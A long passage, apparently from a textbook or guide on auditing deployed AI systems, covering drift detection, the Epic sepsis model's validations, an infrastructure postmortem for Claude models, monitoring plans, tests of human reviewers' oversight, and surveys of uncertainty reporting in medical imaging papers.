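Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the index would reach 0.25, the level at which a bank considers rebuilding. They used ten equal bins and treated the original shares as known exactly.

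| Current customers | No change in the population | Moderate change (true index 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | Almost never | 4.3% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.03% |

They count the last figure as a failure to detect a real change. That is a little harsh, since a bank might reasonably tolerate a true index of 0.1, which is well below 0.25. The stronger objection is that the same change would push a small lender towards a rebuild more than half the time and a large lender almost never.

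Large lenders can also overlook real changes. In an example by du Pisanie and Visagie, one of ten equal risk groups shrinks from 10% to 5% of customers and another grows to 15%. The index is 0.055, which counts as stable under the rule. Yet with 100,000 customers, the index would exceed about 0.00017 by chance only 5% of the time, and the observed value is more than 300 times that limit. Whether the bank should worry depends on which group grew, which the index does not measure.

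The choice of bins also affects the index. If the shares in ten bins change from 10% each to alternating 5% and 15%, the index is 0.275. If the bank merges neighbouring pairs into five bins, each still holds 20%, and the index is zero.

An empty bin is also a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The version of the formula in Potgieter and colleagues skips empty bins. Suppose the highest-income quarter of the bank's applicants disappears and the remaining applicants are spread evenly across the other three bins. The index is then about 0.07, which counts as stable. If 1% of applicants were still in the top bin, it would be about 0.84. An auditor should check how the bank's software handles empty bins.

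A significance test can account for sample size, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives the standard error of the index that such a test needs. But with a million customers, a test for any change at all will flag differences too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues instead have the bank state the largest change it would tolerate in any risk category, such as five percentage points, and their test raises an alarm only if the data show a larger change.

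The bank can convert this tolerance into a limit on the change in its overall default rate. Suppose five risk categories have default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which add up to 30%. If no category's share moves by more than five points, the overall default rate can't change by more than 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5 points. This limit holds only while the default rate within each category stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept drift.

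### Tests on many variables at once

A bank that checks 30 variables every month at the 5% level runs 360 tests a year and can expect about 18 false alarms. It could still miss a change in how variables combine. For example, the share of applicants who are both young and heavily indebted could rise while the overall shares of young applicants and of large debts stay the same.

Two-sample tests compare whole records instead. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used a typical procedure on chest X-rays:

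1. Take 200 earlier cases and 200 new ones, and measure the distance between the two groups.
2. Pool the 400 cases and divide them at random into two groups of 200.
3. Measure the distance again, and repeat this 999 times.
4. Count how many random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one.

If nine of the 999 do, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01. The distance measure was an approximation of the maximum mean discrepancy. It compares the averages of many transformed versions of the data, so it can detect changes in spread or in combinations of variables that ordinary averages would miss.

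These tests need many cases. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, artificially increased the share of men in sets of chest X-rays. With 500 images, their detector never came close to raising an alarm. With 4,000, it raised one only when the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 new X-rays.

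Sensitivity also depended on the age of the additional patients. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 set off the detector, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 to do the same. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector that reliably catches one kind of drift will catch another.

### Detectors that follow the error rate

If the right answers arrive, the bank can monitor errors directly. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a list of recent results and, after each new one, tries every way of cutting the list into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a set limit, it reports a change and discards the older results. In the basic version the limit is

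√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the permitted rate of false alarms.

Suppose the bank records each default as an error. With 1,000 older loans, 1,000 newer ones and δ at 5%, the default rate would have to rise by about 11 percentage points to trigger an alarm. A refinement that accounts for the variance reduces this to seven or eight points if the rate starts at 5%. A single planned comparison of the same loans could detect a rise of about two points. Checking after every loan makes the test less sensitive, as it does with the anytime-valid methods described earlier.

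The greater difficulty in lending is that the bank must wait 12 months to learn whether a loan has defaulted, and by then it has approved another year of loans with the same model. Even then, there may be too few defaults to detect drift reliably. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, so it expects five defaults. If the prediction is right, ten or more defaults would be surprising, with a probability of about 3%. But if the true risk had doubled to 10%, the lender would still see ten or more only about 55% of the time.

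The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the model starts wrongly rejecting creditworthy applicants, the default rate among approved loans may even fall.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Researchers have developed methods to estimate a model's performance before the true outcomes are known. Each method is valid for one kind of drift and can fail badly for another.

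The simplest method is to average the model's predicted risks for this month's applicants, which gives a good estimate of their default rate if the model is well calibrated. When the advertising campaign raises the average prediction from 5% to 6%, the bank can expect about 6% to default. During the tourism slump, however, nothing in the applications changes, so the estimate stays at 5% while actual defaults rise.

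Another method, designed for label drift, uses the earlier formula for correcting a machine judge's verdicts. Suppose the model used to flag 70% of future defaulters and 10% of everyone else. If it now flags 16% of applicants, the estimated share of defaulters is (0.16 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 10%. At the earlier flag rate of 13%, the same formula gives 5%, so defaults appear to have doubled. The calculation assumes that defaulters look the same as before. If the extra flags came from the new lender's marketing enquiries, the estimate would double even though nobody's risk had changed.

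The bank can't tell from unlabelled data alone which assumption holds. It can use these estimates to decide when to investigate, but an audit still needs a sample of real outcomes.

### Alarms without measured harm

Kore and colleagues used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. They had 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after the disease arrived, and a model for detecting 14 conditions. They tracked the model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

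The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. A detector that combined image features with the model's outputs raised an alarm, but after a delay. A hospital that withdrew its model at that alarm would have lost a tool whose average performance was stable.

Kore and colleagues conclude instead that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance. Their argument is strongest where labels are slow or expensive to obtain, because a hospital can use an alarm on its inputs to decide when to pay for a new test. A stable average can also hide a problem. When the researchers varied the mix of patients from two of the hospital's sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for some conditions moved more.

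Badea and colleagues tested whether alarms correspond to harm. The X-ray classifiers they studied summarise an image as 1,024 numbers, then compute their outputs from weighted sums of those numbers. Some changes to the numbers leave every sum the same, as adding 1 to x and subtracting 1 from y leaves x + y the same. The researchers made six such changes, which could not affect any diagnosis. A monitor applied to the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while one applied to the outputs never did.

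They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the model's average predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. The internal signals did no better than guessing the average worsening every time, although one of them best predicted losses in AUROC. The alterations were artificial, and neither classifier reached the quality the researchers had planned to require, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital. But the six harmless changes don't depend on image quality or diagnostic skill, and they are enough to prove that an alarm can be statistically correct and medically irrelevant.

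### Harm without a drift alarm

A model can perform badly after release without drifting, because it may have performed badly from the start. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test run by people other than the developer on data from patients the developer had not used.

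Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported that the study covered nearly 30,000 patients and that Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of cases. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* put the AUROC at 0.63, compared with Epic's reported 0.76 to 0.83, and stated that the model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* noted that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group that alerts could have helped most.

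Part of the dispute was about the audit criterion, the definition of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

A drift monitor compares a hospital's current patients with its earlier ones, so it would not have flagged a model that had always ranked this hospital's patients inaccurately. Only a local test comparing the model's output with the correct answers could have revealed the problem.

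The same hospital also had a case of harmful drift in April 2020, when it switched the model off because COVID-19 was causing too many false alerts. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) explains that fever is related to sepsis differently in COVID patients than in most of the patients in the training data. This was concept drift, but the inputs also changed visibly and alerts rose, so even a simple count of alerts could have detected it.

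Later studies found that the model's performance varied greatly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

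The timing of a test also affects its result. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes how Michigan researchers examined the Epic sepsis model's scores for 77,000 adults. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected what doctors already believed. A monitoring dashboard that counted predictions from the whole stay would have shown a good result for a model that gave little early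 warning.

### The replacement model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version outperformed the first at every site.

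| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied its alert threshold from another site could get a very different sensitivity. The last row also matters because, on Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases.

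According to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, three years after the new release. An auditor who reads a favourable study should check which version the hospital runs.

The study also shows why performance is harder to measure once a model is in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, so the alert can make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Conversely, if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm.

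None of these validations follows a single model for long enough to show gradual decline. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, came closer by building imitations of commercial sepsis models from public hospital data. One that used Epic's inputs fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. This shows that such a model can become almost useless if nobody updates it, but it does not show that Epic's own product did. Evidence from lending is even weaker, because du Pisanie and colleagues explicitly do not examine how a detected change affects default predictions.

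### Changes in how a language model runs

A language model's output can get worse even if the model itself doesn't change. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The second occasionally inserted wrong characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third sometimes excluded the most probable next word from selection.

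The first fault began on 5 August, when it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late August and deployed a fix for this fault on 4 September.

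Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem. The company's reasons included noisy tests, a model that often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations. Symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose an affected request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests are affected, average accuracy falls by 0.16 points. Detecting this would take about 340,000 questions, by the sample-size formula given earlier for comparing two language models, with the same variance of 1/9. If 16% are affected, the average falls by 3.2 points, and about 850 questions are enough. Some users fared much worse than the average because the system tended to keep sending the same person's follow-up messages to the wrong server.

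An auditor who records only the model's version number would miss all three faults. The company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, which would at least expose the tests to the same faults. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, since their reports had helped isolate these faults.

Monitoring can also produce false alarms when a model's default answer changes but its ability does not. Suppose a language model is tested each month on whether 500 contracts contain an illegal clause, and all 500 do. If one version answers "yes" almost every time and the next answers "no" almost every time, the score falls from close to 100% to close to zero, even though neither version can tell a legal contract from an illegal one. Each would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of legal and illegal contracts.

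### Deciding in advance when to retest

Practitioners agree that they need to monitor AI systems but have few settled methods. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the NIST report numbered AI 800-4, drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
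- operations: whether the service is consistent
- human factors: how people interact with the system
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: wider effects on people

The report calls validated methods "nascent". Workshop participants said that drift is hard to detect, that reliable right answers are scarce, and that it is unclear which baseline to use or how large a deviation should prompt action. One participant noted that it was unclear what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. Because these views come from workshops, they show which problems practitioners recognise but not how common each one is. NIST also lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

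The auditor can include the drift monitor in the audit. One test, used by Badea and colleagues, is to introduce a harmful change and a harmless one and see which sets off an alarm. Past alarms are also evidence if the company recorded how staff responded.

The company should also write down its response before anything goes wrong. The EU AI Act requires a monitoring plan but doesn't specify what should trigger a response. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" alongside a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the methods and pass criteria it will use to test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

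For the triage model, such a plan might allow the company to retrain on each year's new patients and release the result only if it passes a test on patients the model has never seen. The hospital could add its own rules for retesting. Suppose the hospital receives 1,400 patients a week and the model normally flags 5% of them, or 70. If nothing has changed, the weekly count should fall outside the range of 46 to 94 in only about 0.3% of weeks, which means one false alarm about every seven years. Winter flu would cause more alarms, but those would reflect a real change in patients. After an alarm, doctors would have to label a random sample of recent cases within, say, two weeks.

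The hospital should also label a random sample every quarter, even when there has been no alarm, because concept drift may leave the number of flags unchanged. Labeling takes doctors' time, and a hospital may be tempted to skip it after a few uneventful quarters. The plan should therefore name the person responsible and state what happens to the model if nobody labels the sample.

A plan can cover events its writers didn't foresee, such as the pandemic. A rule written in 2019 to retest after a sharp rise in alerts would have applied to the sepsis model in April 2020.

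## Human oversight: what records and experiments show

A company may present nurses' review of a triage model's advice as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such oversight. Records show whether a hospital has arranged for it, but measuring how many of the model's mistakes the nurses catch requires test cases with known correct answers.

### The records an auditor asks for

Suppose a nurse at the hospital looks at every arriving patient, reads the model's advice and makes the final decision. An auditor would ask for six kinds of record.

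| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named overseers for each shift | Someone was responsible | Whether that person had time for the task |
| Training records | Who attended and who passed a test | Whether they apply the training on a busy night |
| Written authority to stop the model | The nurse may switch it off | Whether the nurse knows how, or dares to |
| Log of advice and final decisions | How often the two differed | Which of them was right |
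| Review times | Whether the nurse had time to read the notes | Whether the nurse read them |
| Overrides, with reasons | Nurses sometimes disagree with the model | Whether their objections were correct |

Very short review times are the most informative. If a patient's notes take a minute to read and the nurse confirmed the advice after three seconds, the nurse can't have read the notes unless they did so before the timer started. A ten-minute review is weaker evidence, because the nurse may have opened the record and then gone to help someone else.

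An auditor can run a drill to check whether staff can stop the model, by asking a night-shift nurse to switch it off and carry on without it. Even if the policy gives the right person this authority, they can't switch the model off without the password.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

A log of final decisions doesn't show whether the model's advice changed anyone's mind. The hospital can find out by having nurses record their own judgement before they see the advice. Suppose the model and the nurses are each wrong at first about roughly 50 of 1,000 patients, but only 10 patients are in both groups.

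| First answers | Patients | Nurse ends with the model's answer | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse right, model wrong | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Nurse wrong, model right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Together, the nurses and the system made 45 errors, slightly fewer than either would have made alone. But the nurses replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 25 of 40 cases, which is automation bias. If they had kept those 25 right answers, there would have been 20 errors.

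The extra step takes time. It may also change how nurses use the advice, since they have already committed themselves, so the figures don't apply to a hospital where the advice appears immediately.

### What the logging standards require

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is the European edition of the international logging draft mentioned earlier. A log entry can contain a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity rating. A user override is one of the event types, and people can also add entries by hand. The draft sorts the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight.

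Under this draft, the technical documentation must specify any interaction with human controllers and justify the criteria for logging an event. The draft only recommends timestamps ("should"), although nobody can calculate review times without them. It requires links between events only if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A hospital that wants to match each piece of advice with the nurse's decision would be wise to require such links in its contract with the supplier.

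The draft also distinguishes a "transfer of control" to a person from the person's use of that control, since the first can happen without the second. For example, when an AI agent asks an employee for permission to send a payment, the log may show that control passed to the employee at 14:02 and back to the agent at 14:03, but not whether the employee looked at the amount.

prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard for the EU AI Act, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. A hospital could therefore log that no nurse opened a flagged patient's record within ten minutes, which is much better evidence of absent oversight than a low number of overrides. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take far longer than the Act's minimum of six months. A separate clause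 covers the people involved in review for systems that identify people at a distance.

Its definition of traceability is narrower than an auditor of human oversight would want. The logs must let an authority reconstruct how the system functioned and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A company could fully meet this requirement with logs that contain almost nothing about the nurse.

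Neither the international draft standard nor the European one, prEN 18229-1, was final in June 2026, though voting on the international draft had closed in February (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. The European catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the international standard. Companies that wait for the published versions will have about six months before the duties for Annex III systems apply.

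### Why override rates mislead

An override rate is easy to calculate from a log, but it gives only an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers correct. That limit is the override rate divided by the error rate. In the original test, the triage model was wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, or 5%. If nurses override its advice for 1% of patients, or 10, they correct at most 10 of the 50 errors, or a fifth.

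The auditor has to estimate the error rate from a labelled sample, so this ceiling is uncertain too. The Wilson interval for the model's error rate runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%, which puts the ceiling between 15% and 26%.

The true share is probably lower, because some overrides will be mistakes. If the nurses were right in six of the ten cases, they corrected 12% of the errors and replaced four right answers with wrong ones. The hospital ends up with 48 errors instead of 50.

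The auditor should also count overrides that dismiss a flag separately from those that mark an unflagged patient as urgent. The model made 50 errors, missing 30 urgent patients and falsely flagging 20 others. All ten overrides could have been nurses dismissing false flags, which would have saved some work but found none of the urgent patients the model missed.

Some review procedures make the dangerous errors impossible to catch. If nurses review only the patients whom the model flags, they will not see any of the 30 patients it missed. HIIG, a German research institute, describes a lending process in which risk analysts review the unclear cases, so they may never see an applicant whom the model confidently misjudges.

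A high override rate doesn't show that oversight is working either. If nurses overrode the model's answers for 50 patients chosen at random, they would correct two or three errors and make about 47 right answers wrong, raising the total from about 50 errors to about 95. US banking guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign that a model isn't working, but they can also mean that the reviewers are judging badly.

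### Planting known errors

A stronger test is to give reviewers wrong advice on purpose and count how often they notice. A bank that has people review its lending model could run this test in four steps.

1. Experienced staff choose past applications on which the model was wrong and the right answer is now clear.
2. The bank mixes these into the reviewers' ordinary queue, together with past applications on which the model was right.
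3. Reviewers know that the bank runs such tests, but not when.
4. A second person stops the planted applications before they lead to a real decision.

This is harder in an emergency department, where the patient is in the room and could die from false advice. The hospital would have to simulate a shift with actors or written cases.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. The Wilson interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so the auditor can't be confident that they catch even half. The lower end would exceed 50% only if they caught at least 32.

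That interval is calculated as if the 50 results were independent. If five reviewers each saw ten planted errors, the results are grouped by reviewer. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same reviewer, the 50 cases provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 38% to 79%. A bank with a limited budget should spread the planted errors over as many reviewers as it can.

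The choice of errors matters as much as their number. Invented errors, such as an applicant aged 190, are often too obvious, and reviewers who catch all of them may still miss the subtle mistakes the model makes in practice. Real past errors are better, and they should include both good applicants the model rejected and bad ones it accepted, with a separate result for each.

The rate of planted errors is also a problem. If the model errs in 5% of cases, the bank needs a batch of 1,000 applications to plant 50 errors at that rate. Planting 50 errors among 100 applications would save time, but reviewers who find a mistake in every second file will soon start checking more carefully than usual.

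### Separating skill from distrust

Reviewers can catch more errors by rejecting more advice. Signal detection theory separates this general distrust from the ability to recognise an error. The auditor needs the hit rate H (the share of wrong advice that the reviewer overrides) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of right advice that the reviewer overrides).

The theory assumes that each case causes the reviewer some degree of doubt, that doubt follows a bell curve, and that wrong advice shifts the curve upwards. The reviewer overrides whenever the doubt passes a personal threshold. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, measures the reviewer's skill:

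d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell right advice from wrong. The threshold, −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, measures distrust, and the lower it is, the more readily the reviewer overrides the advice.

The table applies this to three imaginary reviewers who each see 1,000 cases, with wrong advice in 50 of them.

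| Reviewer | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d′ | Threshold | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | About 68 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 | 590 |

A test that used only planted errors would rank B first and give A and C the same score. But B is slightly less skilled than A and scores higher only because B is more suspicious, while C does no better than random guessing.

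A corrects 30 of the model's 50 errors but spoils about 48 of its 950 right answers, so even A leaves more errors than the model made alone. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% would have to override less than about 3.2% of right advice to break even. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 95 cases with right advice, none of them overridden, so the test needs more cases with right advice than with wrong.

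The total counts all errors equally, but in medicine some errors are usually worse than others. It may be acceptable to send 48 patients to a doctor unnecessarily in order to find 30 urgent ones. The hospital should decide before the test how many unnecessary referrals it will accept for each urgent case found, as with any other pass criterion.

### Experiments on people who oversee AI

Researchers have run similar comparisons in the laboratory, where they control the advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a "fair" AI or a generic one that discriminated. They also held interviews and workshops with participants and with experts on fair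 AI.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that human oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

However, EU Policy Lab (2024), the team within the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. In an audit log, their overrides would have looked like sound independent judgment. EU Policy Lab (2025) added that using the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so improving the AI helped, whereas relying on the overseers had not.

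The professionals resemble reviewer C, who overrides right and wrong advice equally often. The comparison is only approximate, because a discriminatory AI can still give sensible advice about many individual applicants. The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but that doesn't prove that a professional would miss a plainly unfair recommendation.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations, using advice of the kind a large language model might give. The advice came from simulated AI models that preferred candidates of certain races. The researchers built in these preferences, so they knew what bias each participant had faced. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported that people's choices reflected the AI's preferences. Bias fell by 13%, a worthwhile but partial reduction,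 when participants first took an implicit association test, a short exercise that aims to detect subconscious bias.

In the two experiments, the European professionals mostly followed their own judgment, while the résumé screeners tended to follow the AI's advice. The participants, tasks and advice all differed, so it is hard to say why the results diverged. Auditors therefore have no standard rate of automation bias to take from the literature and have to test the reviewers who will do the job.

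Adding a person can make decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement increased the uptake of automated decision-making but reduced its accuracy. It also notes that earlier studies found people relying too little on algorithmic recommendations in some cases and too much in others. Accuracy can fall, as it did with Reviewer A, when most of the advice is right and a few unnecessary changes in every hundred cases outweigh the corrections.

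### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Critics of oversight rules argue that the rules legitimise flawed systems. A legislator or buyer who would otherwise reject a system accepts it because a person will check its output. If that person can't catch the errors, the rule has spread the system without making it safer, and the reviewer gets the blame when something goes wrong. Higher uptake combined with lower accuracy is consistent with this argument, although one experiment can't show that legislators and hospital managers reason as its participants did.

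Defenders reply that human oversight can work if someone designs and tests the conditions for it. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* takes this position and says the standards behind the Act should set requirements for choosing, implementing and testing oversight measures, with human participants where necessary. These measures could include explanations of the system's output, better screens and training. The brief acknowledges that no standard can prescribe the right measures for every system, but it calls for verifiable results.

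Reviewers have the best chance of improving on the model when they have information it lacks. HIIG gives the examples of a loan applicant whose income has changed because of parental benefits, or who could offer property as security. A bank could design its review procedure around such cases and plant errors of that kind. Reviewing such cases is a much more promising task than redoing the model's calculation from the same data.

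The main question is whether people with enough time, information and feedback catch enough errors to justify relying on them. The experiments on hiring and lending don't settle this, because they measured how people performed under particular conditions, which may not have been the best ones. But given their results, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that oversight works.

An auditor can apply that burden without taking a side by first judging the system as if nobody reviewed it, then crediting reviewers only with what they achieved in a test. The triage model alone finds 30 of 60 urgent patients, so without a test of the reviewers, the auditor should report a sensitivity of 50%. Suppose that in a simulated shift nurses catch 30 of 50 planted cases in which the model missed an urgent patient, and wrongly dismiss 5% of its correct flags. If they do as well in real use and see every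 patient, they will find 18 of the 30 patients the model missed and wrongly dismiss one or two of the 30 it found. Sensitivity would then rise to about 78%, or between about 71% and 84% allowing for uncertainty in the nurses' 60% catch rate.

### From the laboratory to real work

Researchers rely on laboratory experiments partly because they have few alternatives. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the résumé study, told HCAMag that real hiring data is almost impossible to get because it is sensitive and raises privacy concerns. Experiments give researchers more control over conditions, but they leave out much of what affects reviewers in their daily work.

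Workload is the easiest part to quantify. At the hospital's 200 arrivals a day, reviewing each patient for two minutes takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full shift for one nurse. If the hospital sets aside only two hours a day, the nurse has 36 seconds per patient. A participant in an experiment might do far better than that nurse because no patients are waiting, or might do worse because nothing is at stake.

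Liability could discourage or encourage overrides. A nurse who wrongly overrides the model may have to explain herself, while one who followed it can cite its output. But if a hospital disciplines nurses for missed patients and never for unnecessary referrals, they have good reason to override too often. An experiment in which nobody can lose a job or face a lawsuit won't show which pressure is stronger.

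Laboratory results are therefore more useful for discovering how oversight can fail than for predicting how often it will. To estimate that rate, the hospital needs to run its own planted-error test under conditions as close as possible to real shifts. Suppose the 30 catches out of 50 came from two such tests, with 20 out of 25 at a quiet pace and 10 out of 25 at a busy one. If pace made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The 60% average would then be too low for quiet shifts and too high for busy ones, and the hospital would know that it needs a second nurse on busy nights more than another training course.

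## Surveys of published evaluations: how often uncertainty is reported

A performance claim is much easier to judge if it comes with a confidence interval, or at least with the number of cases and errors it is based on. Several teams have counted how many published evaluations include this information. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, because some count only confidence intervals and others accept any statistical test or measure of spread.

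### Medical imaging papers

In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. A segmentation model outlines a structure, such as a tumour, in an image. Two researchers coded each paper independently, and three others settled disagreements. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of variability and only one gave a confidence interval, although 83.3% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed the best existing ones.

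The team then estimated the missing intervals. Segmentation papers usually report the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. The researchers used results from an earlier competition to fit a curve that predicts the spread of a model's Dice scores from their average. They checked it against 56 other competitions and applied it to the 77 papers that gave enough detail. The median interval was 0.03 wide, but the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01.

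This doesn't prove that the gaps were due to chance, since an interval around one method's score is not an interval around the difference between two methods' scores. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) addressed the difference directly in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, which added 126 classification papers from the same conference, for a total of 347. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance.

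The calculated probability that the second-ranked method was in fact at least as good as the first exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. These percentages are based on only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers, because the others lacked a separate test set, its size, or comparable scores for two methods.

The probability that a claim was false exceeded 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. It can't exceed 50%, because the second-ranked method did worse in the test. Taken together, the figures imply that between 19% and 38% of the classification claims were false, and between 9% and 23% of the segmentation claims. The 86% figure is higher because it includes claims that are probably true, such as those with a 6% chance of being false.

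Even those ranges depend on an assumption about how often two methods fail on the same image, which the papers seldom report and the researchers had to estimate. Suppose one method is right on 91% of 500 images and another on 90%. If they never fail on the same image, the researchers' formula gives a 30% chance that the second is at least as good. The chance is 16% if they share 35 errors, and under 2% if the second fails on every image where the first does.

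In their main analysis, the researchers assumed that both methods are right on the same 67% of images. This is impossible at accuracies of 91% and 90%, because both must then be right on at least 81%. In such cases they used the nearest possible value, which here means that the methods share no errors. That is unrealistic, since some images are probably hard for both, and it makes the claim look as doubtful as possible. They repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% and reached similar conclusions. But if the two accuracies average more than about 91.5%, the same value replaces all three percentages, so repeating the analysis can't reveal the problem.

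Other errors work in the opposite direction. The calculation doesn't account for researchers who try many models on the same test set and report the best, or for test data that leaked into training. Christodoulou and colleagues name both as major causes of false claims.

### Language-model benchmarks

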